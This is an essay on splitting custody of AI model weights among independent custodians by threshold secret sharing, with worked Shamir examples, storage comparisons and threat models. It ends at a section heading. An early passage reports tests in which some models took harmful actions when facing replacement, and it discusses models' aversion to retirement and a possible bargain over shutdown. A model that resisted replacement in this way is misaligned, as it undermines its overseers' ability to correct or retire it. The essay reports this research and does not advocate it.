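# Splitting Custody of AI Model Weights by Threshold Secret Sharing

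## What shared custody of model weights is meant to achieve

Shared custody of model weights is a proposed way to preserve an AI model after the company that made it fails, changes owners or loses interest. The company (the depositor) stores an encrypted copy of the model and gives a piece of the key to each of several independent organisations in different countries (the custodians). A fixed number of custodians, say three out of five, must act together to decrypt it. The model then remains recoverable and secret even if one or two custodians go bankrupt, suffer a fire or act dishonestly. The underlying technique, threshold secret sharing, is decades old, and organisations already use it to protect encryption keys and digital money. Using it to preserve AI models is new, so anyone who designs such a scheme has to borrow heavily from those older fields.

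### What there is to keep, and why

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, many billions of them in a large system. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, describes the weights as amounting to a single computer file, and access to that file as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a more cautious claim, that in some but not all cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost.

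Storing a model's weights is cheap. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, reports three language models' estimates of the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all below $100 a year. These are guesses by chatbots, but even a cost a hundred times higher would be small for an AI company. Keeping old models running for customers is expensive, so companies retire them from service and decide separately whether to keep the weights.

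*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives four reasons for keeping the weights of old models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers can still learn from old models. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. And models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four reasons.

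Concerns about shutdown avoidance and welfare together suggest a bargain in which a company might offer to keep an AI system's weights if the system accepts retirement. *Model weight preservation* favours making deals with AI systems in general but doubts this particular offer. It mainly compares weights to DNA. A man who learns that a laboratory will keep his genome and one day grow flourishing people from it has no reason to expect to survive as one of them, and a model might reason the same way about its weights. The paper grants that weights encode a model's psychology while DNA does not encode a person's, but replies that an exact psychological double of you in another galaxy would not be you either.

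For a bargain, though, it may be enough that the model wants its weights kept, whatever the metaphysics. The evidence that models want this is mixed. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many models, especially the older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that newer ones are significantly less so. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, rejects the bargaining argument, arguing that if a company needs a policy to avoid provoking its AI into dangerous behaviour, it should not have built that AI. He still finds the case for preservation considerable once he adds the other reasons.

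If the offer does have some value, that value depends on whether the model believes it, and a model cannot inspect a company's storage or take the company to court. A deposit with outsiders improves the offer in one respect, because the company can no longer break its word alone.

### One company's promise

Anthropic's commitment, made on 4 November 2025, covers the weights of all models it has publicly released and all models it puts to significant internal use "moving forward". It lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The wording seems to exclude internal models from before that date, as well as experimental models that never saw much use. When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model, records any preferences about the development of future models, and keeps the record with the weights. It does not commit to acting on those preferences.

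In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, the company later restated the commitment with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. It also went further, saying it would try to find a way to preserve the weights even if Anthropic ceased to exist, but it named no method. It then announced, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that it would keep that model available to paying subscribers after its retirement on 5 January 2026, while declining to promise the same for every model. The original page was still online with the same wording in August 2026, so Anthropic had not formally extended the commitment's duration by then.

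No other large developer appears to have made a comparable promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories, and Fortune (2026) said Anthropic's public stance on possibly conscious AI set it apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in 2025 after users protested its retirement, as Häggström recounts, but that decision only concerned access to one product.

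Anthropic's commitment ends when the company does, which is when the weights most need a keeper. A bankrupt company's property passes into an estate that exists to pay creditors, and Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, warns that even working out which AI assets belong to that estate is not simple. Whoever buys the weights from the estate has made no such commitment. Even while the company is healthy, the commitment depends on one organisation, whose board can change its mind and whose administrators can make mistakes, and outsiders cannot check that the file exists.

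Governments can also override a developer's intentions. In June 2026 the US government banned the use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) discusses the ban alongside the company's later silence on open models. Banning the use of a model is much less severe than ordering its deletion, but a state that can impose such a ban on a company within its territory can probably order deletion too.

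### Encryption, keys and shares

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a short secret number, so that nobody without the key can read the result, called the ciphertext. RAND, an American research institute, lists encryption among its security controls for model weights, along with restricting access to authorised staff. Encryption suits a preservation scheme because the depositor can leave copies of the ciphertext in many places at little risk. The safety of the weights then depends on a key short enough to write on a slip of paper. Losing the key makes the weights unrecoverable, however many copies of the ciphertext survive, and if the key leaks, anyone with a copy of the ciphertext can recover the model.

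Secret sharing uses software to turn that key into *n* shares, one for each custodian. The depositor sets a threshold, or *k*-of-*n*, rule beforehand: any *k* of the shares recover the key, and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. Tearing the key into five strips would instead give each holder a fifth of the secret, and recovering the key would take all five.

In a 3-of-5 arrangement, any three of five shares are enough to recover the key. For example, a depositor might encrypt the weights, split the key into five shares, destroy the original key, and give one share each to a university in Zurich, a national archive in Ottawa, a law firm in Singapore, a charity in Nairobi and a bank in Montevideo. If the law firm later dissolves and a flood ruins the bank's vault, the other three custodians can still combine their shares, recover the key and decrypt the weights, a step known as reconstruction.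 If instead the law firm and the bank are both corrupt and pool their shares, they learn nothing about the key. They need a third custodian to join them, and such unauthorised cooperation is called collusion.

Over a long period, the custodians will change. Those who remain can then replace the old shares with new shares of the same secret, possibly held by new custodians. This is called resharing.

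Many organisations keep keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it on request without revealing it. The depositor could create and split the key inside such a device, so that no person ever sees it whole, and a custodian could keep its share in another. This is done in a scripted, witnessed procedure called a key ceremony. However, a module is a single device in one building, and if it breaks, its contents may be hard to recover because it is designed never to release them.

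### What the scheme must withstand

The dangers to a deposit fall into two groups, loss and release.

Loss means that nobody can recover the model any more. There are four main ways for this to happen:

- **Deletion.** An administrator makes a mistake, or a new owner sees no reason to go on paying for storage.
- **Insolvency.** The depositor or a custodian fails, and a liquidator lets the storage contract lapse.
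- **Disaster.** Fire, flood or war destroys a site. If custodians share a city or a cloud provider, one event can take out several of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure.
- **Destruction by court order.** A court or regulator may decide that a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses "model disgorgement", a family of methods for nullifying the effect of such training, and deleting the weights is the bluntest way to achieve that.

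Release means that someone obtains the model without the approval the scheme demands:

- **Theft.** An intruder or an insider copies enough shares, together with the ciphertext. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND suggesting that even large investments in security may not stop the best-resourced attackers, such as states.
- **Defection.** Custodians break the agreement for money, from conviction or under pressure from their own government.
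- **Compelled disclosure.** A court, a police force or an intelligence service orders a custodian to hand over its share, perhaps in secret.

Insolvency belongs partly in the second group as well, since a liquidator may sell what it finds.

Most measures against one group make the other worse. More copies help against fire and give a thief more places to try. A custodian who backs up its share in three offices has made it harder to lose and easier to steal. Custodians in many countries make it hard for any one court to destroy the deposit, but they also increase the number of governments that can demand a share. The choice of threshold shows the conflict most plainly. With five custodians, the possible rules compare as follows:

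| Rule | Lost shares it survives | Stolen or betrayed shares it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2-of-5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 0 | 4 |

Each row adds up to four, so raising the threshold by one protects against one more traitor but one fewer accident. A depositor who wants more protection against both has to add custodians, each of which is another organisation to vet and keep in touch with. The table assumes that custodians fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons, which is optimistic.

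Losing a model and leaking it are both irreversible, and which is worse depends on the model. A system that could help someone build a weapon calls for a higher threshold than one of mainly historical interest. Häggström thinks a sufficiently dangerous model should not be kept at all.

### The copies that stay behind

Shared custody protects only the deposited copy. While the depositor is in business, it will normally keep working copies of the weights on its own servers, and often on those of partners. For instance, Tessera and Janus (2025) point out in *On Deprecations* that Amazon's Bedrock service hosts Claude models separately from Anthropic. A thief who breaks into any of those systems does not need the custodians, and a court can order the company to produce the model.

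The limit matters much more for controlling release than for preventing loss. The deposit protects against loss whatever happens to the other copies, because the model survives as long as one good copy does. But keeping the model secret requires protecting every copy, and while working copies exist, the threshold controls only one of several ways to get the model. The threshold controls access to the model only once the depositor has deleted its own copies, or has gone out of business without anyone else acquiring them, as a buyer might in a bankruptcy sale. Until then, the most a depositor can expect from the scheme is that the deposit won't be the easiest copy to steal.

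### When something simpler will do

Threshold custody is laborious, and for many models it would be a waste of effort.

Several unencrypted copies in separate places guard well against loss. With five copies (the 1-of-5 row of the table), four can be lost without losing the model, but any one dishonest keeper can publish it. That is acceptable when a leak would do no harm, as with a small or long-superseded model. Encrypting the copies under one key helps only as far as someone can be trusted with that key, which is the original problem again.

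The established commercial approach is to use a single escrow agent. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* advertises an arrangement in which a supplier or its customer deposits model weights, training data, configurations and deployment settings with a neutral company, which releases them if the supplier fails, drops support or changes its terms in a way that breaks the customer's operations. This suits a business that needs its software to keep working for the length of a contract, under a legal system that both parties trust. It falls short over decades, or for a model that governments would like to have, because the agent is another single point of failure that can itself fail, leak the weights or receive a court order.

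Public release is the most durable option and the only irrevocable one. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no bankruptcy or court can eliminate it, as long as somebody keeps a copy. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. For a harmless model with no commercial secrets left in it, publication is cheaper and more reliable than any form of custody. It is the wrong choice for a dangerous model, and perhaps also where the promise to preserve the weights was made for the model's own sake, since anyone can then run or alter it. Anthropic lists open-weight models among the choices whose welfare implications it intends to think about.

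That leaves threshold custody for models that are too risky or too valuable to publish, that should outlast any one institution, and that no single keeper can be trusted with. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on how countries might cope if they lost access to foreign AI, calls possession of weights necessary but not sufficient for a fallback. A deposit also has to include the code and documentation needed to run the model on hardware from a later decade.

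### Earlier proposals for splitting weights

Several people have proposed dividing a model among parties who do not fully trust one another. Nearly all of these people want the parties to control a working model jointly, and that aim leads to different designs.

The earliest proposal, *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic and colleagues, 2018), gives each party a separate portion of a model's parameters. The paper examines how hard it would be for one party to fill in the rest, a task it calls model completion. Security depends on the difficulty of retraining the missing parts, which is a weaker guarantee than a true secret share provides. The design also works against preservation, because each portion exists in only one place and the loss of any party damages the model.

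*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes two stricter methods. A developer could split every parameter into shares and have the holders compute on them jointly, or could encrypt the model so that reading its results requires every party's private key. Both let people use a model that none of them can copy. Both are slow, since even the best encrypted systems ran about a hundred times slower than ordinary ones when the survey appeared in 2024. A preservation scheme avoids this slowdown because nobody runs the model while it is in custody.

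A newer technique, from *Unextractable Protocol Models*, cuts the overhead sharply by avoiding encryption. Each participant holds a fragment of the network, and the system periodically applies random, reversible transformations at the boundaries between fragments. The network behaves as before, but fragments stolen before and after a transformation do not fit together. In tests on two small language models, a transformation every 30 seconds added 3% to response time and 10% to memory use. The technique is meant to prevent any participant from ever possessing the complete weights, whereas a preservation scheme must ensure that someone can eventually obtain them.

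The closest match in mechanism is a proposal from the research group Forethought. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a coalition of democracies building artificial general intelligence together. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founding members, two thirds of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, the classic threshold method. The draft treaty names nine founding members, which makes this a 6-of-9 rule. The rule is meant to stop the United States from seizing the system once it exists.

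The plan's legal and cryptographic rules give power to different coalitions, a mismatch that any designer of such a scheme could repeat. Major decisions, including the release of weights, also need two thirds of the vote, and the United States holds 52%, so none can pass without American consent. But if each founding member holds one share, six of the others could decrypt the weights without American involvement. Forethought presents the note as work in progress, and its author has since grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

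*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers joint control through tamper-resistant devices that enforce agreed rules on AI chips. States could use them to share a model without being able to extract its weights, or to hold a veto over one another's computing power. However, a rule requiring states to share their technology would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider. Threshold custody is one way to fill that role without trusting any single party.

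The vendor private.me advertises a product that splits model weights across three cloud providers under a 2-of-3 rule. It protects a bank from a breach at one provider. The bank still controls all three accounts, so the providers are not custodians in the sense used here. If the bank failed, all the pieces would pass to its liquidator.

One institutional proposal is aimed at preservation itself. Tessera and Janus report that representatives of two groups, their own Anima Labs and Upward Spiral, have publicly offered to help form a foundation to look after retired models while respecting developers' trade secrets. They would want it to do more than store files, because they think archived weights are no substitute for a model that people can still talk to. Their account does not mention splitting custody.

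Nobody seems to have worked out a detailed plan yet for dividing a model among independent custodians so that it outlasts its maker. A depositor today would have to combine methods proven elsewhere: secret sharing from cryptography, key ceremonies from the organizations that guard the internet's master keys, and working practices from firms that store digital assets.

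## Splitting the weights or splitting the key

A depositor who wants several custodians to guard a model can divide the file of weights among them, which may run to terabytes, or encrypt the file and divide only the 32-byte key. The same mathematics works for both. The choice affects how much the custodians must store, how easily they can replace their shares later and, above all, how long the model stays secret.

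### Shamir's scheme

George Blakley published a threshold scheme in June 1979, and Adi Shamir published a more efficient one that November. Shamir (1979), *How to Share a Secret*, starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that the cabinet can be opened only if six or more of them are present. Padlocks can do this, but each possible group of five needs its own lock, which only the other six scientists can open. That requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, so Shamir used a curve instead.

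Through a single point you can draw any number of straight lines, but only one line passes through two given points. In the same way, three points fix a parabola, and *k* points fix a single curve of degree *k* − 1, meaning one whose formula goes up to that power of *x*. So for a 3-of-5 rule, the depositor hides the secret in a parabola and gives each custodian one point on it. With small numbers the procedure looks like this:

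1. Pick a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of custodians. Here it is 97, and the secret is 42. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97, so that 100 becomes 3.
2. Draw two more numbers at random between 0 and 96, say 7 and 11, and form f(x) = 42 + 7x + 11x².
3. Work out f(1) to f(5) and give one result to each custodian.
4. Destroy the formula.

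| Custodian (x) | 42 + 7x + 11x² | Share (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 162 | 65 |
| 4 | 246 | 52 |
| 5 | 352 | 61 |

The secret is the height of the curve at x = 0. Three custodians can find that height without working out the curve's formula, by multiplying each share by a fixed number and adding the results. The multipliers depend only on which custodians take part. A custodian's multiplier is the product of two fractions, one for each of the other custodians. Each fraction is the other custodian's position divided by the result of subtracting the custodian's own position from it. For the custodian at 1, working with those at 2 and 3, this gives 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3. The other two multipliers are −3 and 1. The sum is 3·60 − 3·3 + 65 = 236, and subtracting 2·97 leaves 42.

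Custodians 2, 3 and 4 have different multipliers (6, −8 and 3) and get 6·3 − 8·65 + 3·52 = −346. Adding 4·97 gives 42 again. If custodian 2 misreads its 3 as a 4, the first group gets 39 and cannot tell that a share is wrong. Later schemes therefore add a method for checking shares.

### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose custodians 1 and 2 collude. They know that the curve has height 60 at x = 1 and height 3 at x = 2, and they want its height at 0. For each of the 97 possible secrets, exactly one parabola fits what they know. If they guess 42, it is the real one, and if they guess 10, it is 10 + 55x + 92x². Because the depositor drew the two extra numbers at random, these parabolas were all equally likely, so the two shares give the colluders no reason to prefer any secret.

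With 60 and 3 filled in, the recovery sum for the first three custodians becomes "third share plus 74". Each possible third share gives a different secret, and the colluders don't know the third share. A faster computer would not help them, because the shares they hold don't contain the missing information.

This depends on keeping only remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, the first two shares would be 60 and 100. Colluders who knew that the depositor had used only non-negative whole numbers could work out that the secret was an even number from 20 to 46, which leaves 14 candidates instead of 97.

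The same method works for real keys, which are much longer than two digits. Software either uses a prime larger than the key or cuts the key into short blocks and shares each block separately. Shamir also lists some useful features. A sixth custodian could receive f(6), which is 92, without changing the other shares. The depositor can give a more trusted institution two points, so that it counts double towards the threshold. A new curve through the same secret produces a fresh set of shares, which is the basis of resharing.

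### Blakley's planes

Blakley's scheme hides the secret in a point in space instead of on a curve. *CS 594*, a set of lecture slides (Block, 2026), describes the case of a threshold of three. Each custodian holds a plane, and any three of the planes cross at a single point. Two planes cross in a line. If the secret is one coordinate of the point, two colluders learn nothing about it from the line, as long as the line runs through every possible value of that coordinate.

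Each share in Blakley's scheme is a plane, which takes several numbers to write down, while Shamir's share is a single number, so Shamir calls Blakley's scheme somewhat less efficient. Shamir's shares also define planes, though. In the example above, custodian 2's share means that secret + 2a + 4b = 3, where *a* and *b* are the two random numbers, and this equation describes a plane. Shamir's formula fixes the tilt of every plane in advance, so a custodian only has to store its plane's position.

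### Three ways to use secret sharing on a model

Take a model of 2 terabytes, which is what a trillion parameters occupy at two bytes each, and a 4-of-7 rule.

The most direct design splits the whole file into shares. Software cuts the weights into small blocks and runs Shamir's scheme on each one, using three new random numbers for each block. Each custodian receives 2 terabytes of data that looks like noise, so the shares total 14 terabytes. This design has no key to lose or ciphertext to attack. Each share must be at least as long as the file if the shares are to reveal nothing. In the example modulo 97, the missing third share needed 97 possible values, one for each possible secret, so it had to be as long as the secret.

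The usual alternative is for the depositor to encrypt the file with a cipher such as AES and split only the key into seven shares. Each custodian gets one key share and a complete copy of the ciphertext, so the total is again 14 terabytes, plus a few hundred bytes for the key shares. Reconstruction takes four key shares but only one good copy of the ciphertext, so a custodian whose disks fail can still help if it kept its key share somewhere else. The depositor can also leave spare copies of the ciphertext with libraries or cloud providers that hold no key share.

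This design splits only the encryption key, which is short enough to fit on a sheet of paper. Resharing it involves a few bytes per custodian instead of terabytes, and some methods let custodians decrypt the weights without rebuilding the key in one place. Shamir had this use in mind for secret sharing. Encryption can protect data, but encrypting the key only creates another key to protect, so the key needs a different kind of method.

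The third design saves space by dividing the ciphertext as well. In 1993, Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, asked whether shares could be shorter than the secret if they only had to withstand attackers with limited computing power. They can, by a wide margin. His method has three steps:

1. Encrypt the file under a random key.
2. Cut the ciphertext into *n* fragments so that any *k* of them rebuild it.
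3. Split the key with Shamir's scheme, and give each custodian one fragment and one key share.

The second step uses information dispersal, which Michael Rabin described in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989). Each fragment is 1/*k* the length of the file, so the *n* fragments together are *n*/*k* times its length. For the 2-terabyte model under a 4-of-7 rule, each custodian stores half a terabyte, and the seven together store 3.5 terabytes.

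Dispersal can use the same kind of curve as Shamir's scheme. Suppose a file consists of the three numbers 42, 7 and 11. Putting all three into the formula gives the fragments 60, 3, 65, 52 and 61, which are the same as the shares in the table above. Here 7 and 11 are part of the data, whereas Shamir's scheme would use random numbers in their place. Dispersal saves space because the five fragments store three numbers instead of one.

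The saving weakens secrecy. Someone who holds the fragments 60 and 3 and knows that the file begins with 42 can work out the 7 and the 11. If random numbers replaced the 7 and the 11, the same person would learn nothing new about the file. This is why Krawczyk encrypts the file before dispersing it. He also criticizes ramp schemes, a compromise in which shares are shorter than the secret and leak a measured amount below the threshold. He argues that the amount leaked is easy to calculate, but that it is hard to determine what an attacker could do with it.

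His proof that encryption fixes the problem is short. Three of the seven custodians hold three key shares and three fragments. They can learn nothing about the key from the shares, and no more from the fragments than from the full ciphertext. Suppose they had a program that could use what they hold to tell which of two files the depositor had encrypted. Anyone could then attack the cipher itself by cutting a complete ciphertext into fragments, making up three random numbers to stand in for the key shares, and running the program. It would work as well as before, because real key shares below the threshold look just like random numbers, so no such program can exist if the cipher is secure.

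| For a 2-terabyte model, 4-of-7 | Whole file shared | Key shared, full ciphertext for all | Krawczyk's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each custodian stores | 2 TB | 2 TB and a key share | 0.5 TB and a key share |
| Total storage | 14 TB | 14 TB | 3.5 TB |
| Bulk data needed to rebuild | 8 TB, from four custodians | 2 TB, from any one copy | 2 TB, from four custodians |
| What one custodian could read if the cipher broke | Nothing | The whole model | At most a quarter of the data |

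### Whether storage cost matters

The storage saving hardly matters for a single model. If the chatbots' guesses about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are right, storing seven full copies of a model that size would cost less than $700 a year, and Krawczyk's method would save roughly $500 of that at most. Paying seven organisations to look after their shares properly would cost far more.

People who design archives worry much more about storage, because their archives are much bigger. In *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard*, Smith, Tabassum and colleagues (2024) discuss collections of many exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Most institutions could not store seven times that much data, and re-encrypting it all under a new cipher could take years. They calculate that reading Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 80-petabyte archive once would take 6.75 months. At the same speed, reading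 a 2-terabyte model would take about seven minutes.

Computation isn't an obstacle either. *POTSHARDS* (Storer, Greenan and colleagues, 2007) describes an archive that splits whole files instead of encrypting them. The prototype processed 2.5 to 5 megabytes a second on the ordinary hardware of the time. Even at that rate, splitting a 2-terabyte model would take five to nine days.

The saving starts to matter when a depositor has many models. Fifty models would need 700 terabytes under either of the bulkier designs and 175 under Krawczyk's method. Even then, the depositor could get part of the saving more simply by splitting the keys among all seven custodians and giving full ciphertexts to only three or four of them.

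### How long the secret lasts

Splitting the whole file into shares gives information-theoretic secrecy, meaning that fewer than four shares are useless to an attacker, however much computing power or mathematical insight the attacker has. Encrypting the file and splitting the key gives computational secrecy, which lasts only as long as nobody finds a practical way to break the cipher.

Storer and colleagues note that an attacker can also copy an encrypted archive today and wait until someone can break the encryption, a strategy that security engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later". Re-encrypting the archive afterwards doesn't protect copies that have already been taken.

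When the depositor splits only the key, every custodian is in that position from the first day, because each already holds the full ciphertext. If someone breaks the cipher thirty years later, any one of the seven custodians in a 4-of-7 scheme could read the model alone. So could any library or cloud provider that holds a spare copy.

Those who favour splitting whole files cite past failures as evidence that encryption may be broken. Storer and colleagues recall that DES, a cipher experts thought secure in 1976, was broken in under a day in 1999. Braun, Buchmann and colleagues (2017), in *LINCOS*, add the example of RSA, a widely used encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Its inventors thought 200-digit numbers left a margin for future developments, but others factored numbers of that size less than thirty years later. Buchmann goes further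 in TU Darmstadt's *Keeping health data under lock and key*, saying we can assume that all encrypted data will be compromised within 20 years.

For AES with a 256-bit key, that prediction seems too sweeping. DES was broken quickly because its key had only 56 bits, few enough for a machine to try every key. A 256-bit key has 200 more bits, and each one doubles the work. Braun and colleagues argue from Moore's law, under which computing speed doubles every 18 months, but at that rate 200 doublings would take 300 years. A large quantum computer could search faster, in effect halving the key to 128 bits, but that would still leave 72 doublings, or over a century. Probably no one will ever open the deposit by trying keys.

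The main danger is a mathematical weakness in the cipher, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is. Smith and colleagues note that people assume AES is secure because two decades of attempts have produced no practical attack. That record is good evidence, but not proof. A proof that any cipher of this kind is secure would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

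Krawczyk's method falls between the two. If the cipher broke, a single custodian would have at most a quarter of the model's data, and three together would have at most three quarters. How useful that would be depends on how well they could retrain the missing part, a problem Martic and colleagues studied as model completion. Storer and colleagues criticise an earlier system, Mnemosyne, on the ground that dispersal does not itself protect the pieces once the encryption fails.

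AONT-RS, a commercial relative of Krawczyk's method used by the storage company Cleversafe, hides the key in the ciphertext instead of splitting it into separate shares. Only someone who has gathered enough pieces can extract the key, and the owner doesn't have to manage keys. But according to Smith and colleagues, if either the cipher or the accompanying hash function (which condenses data into a short fingerprint) is broken, an attacker can recover data from even a single piece.

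With little extra effort, the depositor can reduce the risk from a broken cipher by encrypting the file twice, with two unrelated ciphers and two independent keys, and splitting both keys among the custodians. An attacker then has to break both ciphers. Smith and colleagues describe an archive system, ArchiveSafeLT, that does this, and they warn that combining ciphers carelessly can weaken the whole. If one cipher later looks weak, the custodians can also encrypt the ciphertext again without decrypting it first. The new layer does not protect any copy that someone has already saved, and it adds a key that the custodians must not lose.

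### Weak points of sharing the whole file

When the whole file is split, the stored shares don't rely on a cipher, but their secrecy still depends on how the depositor makes and delivers them. Under a 4-of-7 rule, splitting a 2-terabyte model requires 6 terabytes of random numbers. If the software produces them by stretching a short random seed, the scheme is only as strong as the stretching method. Krawczyk writes that most implementations of perfect secret-sharing schemes end up with only computational secrecy, either for this reason or because someone encrypts the shares to send them.

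The transport problem also applies to POTSHARDS. In Smith and colleagues' comparison of archive systems, POTSHARDS data have information-theoretic protection at rest but only computational protection on the way to the archives. An eavesdropper who recorded enough shares in transit could decrypt them once the encryption was broken and combine them without access to any archive.

LINCOS is an attempt to close that gap. It, too, splits whole files, but it sends the shares over links protected by quantum key distribution, which generates a shared random key over an optical connection and can't be defeated by any amount of computing power. Each bit of data uses up one bit of key. Braun and colleagues tested the system on a network in Tokyo that produced 40 kilobits of key per second, so sending one gigabyte required 2.3 days of accumulated key. At that rate, a single 2-terabyte share would take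 more than twelve years. At the one megabit per second they expected soon, it would take about six months.

A deposit that hardly ever changes can be delivered more easily by hand, since a 2-terabyte share fits on one portable drive that a custodian can collect. LINCOS was designed for hospitals and similar users who constantly add records, whereas a depositor has to hand over a finished model only once. Hand delivery becomes tedious when custodians renew their shares, because each of the seven has to send something to each of the others. Renewing shares of the whole file would take 42 transfers of up to 2 terabytes each.

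Custodians cannot skip the renewals, because over several decades an attacker might break into one custodian after another until it has four shares. Smith and colleagues also mention that Shamir's scheme can be vulnerable if an attacker learns a few bits about each of many shares, even without stealing a whole share. Keeping the shares on disconnected drives should help against that.

### What the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 change

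In late 2026 AI systems found weaknesses in several kinds of cryptography, and headlines about them could lead a depositor to think that encryption in general is failing. To understand what these weaknesses mean for a deposit, it helps to distinguish symmetric ciphers from public-key methods. Symmetric ciphers such as AES encrypt the contents of files, using the same key to lock and unlock them. Public-key methods use one key to lock and another to unlock, so that people who have never met can exchange secrets or verify each other's signatures. In a deposit, AES would protect the stored weights, and the depositor would use public-key methods to send shares over the internet or sign documents.

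The published results concern lattices, the mathematical grids that underlie much of the newer public-key cryptography. On 30 November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices much faster than experts had thought possible. Structured lattices have extra regularity, which makes encryption more efficient. Two US standards meant to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices of this family. Ryan (2026) adds a third, FN-DSA, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

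The algorithm does not break those standards in practice. Its advantage appears only when one parameter of the lattice, the degree, becomes extremely large, and Ryan explains that the standards keep the degree at 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need less computation, and even those are infeasible. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the real standards is an open question.

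Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and none that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers against structured lattices. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and CIRG says they take only slightly less than exponential time.

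A second group of discoveries is more worrying, and the details are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

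The evidence suggests that the weakness is in the older public-key methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (another common public-key method). The official remedy is consistent with this, since ML-KEM replaces the public-key step in which two computers agree on a key, and a symmetric cipher then encrypts the data. If the weakness were in AES, switching to ML-KEM would not fix it. Still, this is an inference about an undisclosed finding, and a depositor choosing a cipher now should check whether more details have come out.

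None of this affects Shamir's scheme, now or later, because its security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. As far as is publicly known, a file encrypted with AES is also unaffected. The delivery of shares is the exposed part of a deposit. The US National Security Agency warns, in the advisory that Tsai also quotes, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a depositor had emailed its key shares under RSA encryption in 2024, someone who recorded the messages might be able to read them within a few years, and four of the shares would be enough to rebuild the key. Resharing would not undo this, because the old shares would still open any old copy of the ciphertext.

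Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms quickly matters more than faith in any one of them. That is good advice for a working computer network, but it is harder to apply to a deposit that may sit untouched for decades with people who could keep an old copy. The pace of discovery in 2026 also makes a cipher's long record of withstanding attacks somewhat less reassuring than it used to be.

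### Which design for which aim

For most models, splitting only the key is better than splitting the weights. The depositor can keep many copies of the ciphertext, resharing is easy, and custodians can rehearse a recovery without moving terabytes of data. The added risk is that someone breaks the cipher, but using two layers of encryption reduces it. Over fifty years, it seems more likely that four of seven custodians will be hacked, bribed or coerced than that someone will break two well-studied ciphers, and splitting the whole file doesn't protect against compromised custodians. If the weights are secret for commercial reasons, those reasons will probably lapse long before anyone breaks the cipher.

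Sharing the whole file makes sense for a model whose release would still do serious harm in several decades, such as one that could help someone build a weapon. Custodians must be able to look after terabytes of data and collect it in person, at the start and again at every resharing. The depositor might as well encrypt the file first, then share both the whole ciphertext and the key, since the key adds only a few dozen bytes for each custodian. Anyone with fewer than four shares would then have to exploit a flaw in the random numbers and also break the cipher.

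Krawczyk's method is best for large collections and for custodians with little storage. It also suits a depositor who is uneasy about giving any single organisation the complete ciphertext but cannot manage sharing whole files. For one model of 2 terabytes, the disk space it saves is not worth much, and recovering the ciphertext depends on four custodians when a single surviving copy could have been enough.

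## How shared keys have been lost and stolen in practice

Companies that look after digital money have divided control of keys among several holders for years, and some have lost the keys or let thieves use them. These failures, along with one failed election, are the closest a depositor has to field experience.

### How custodians of digital money divide control

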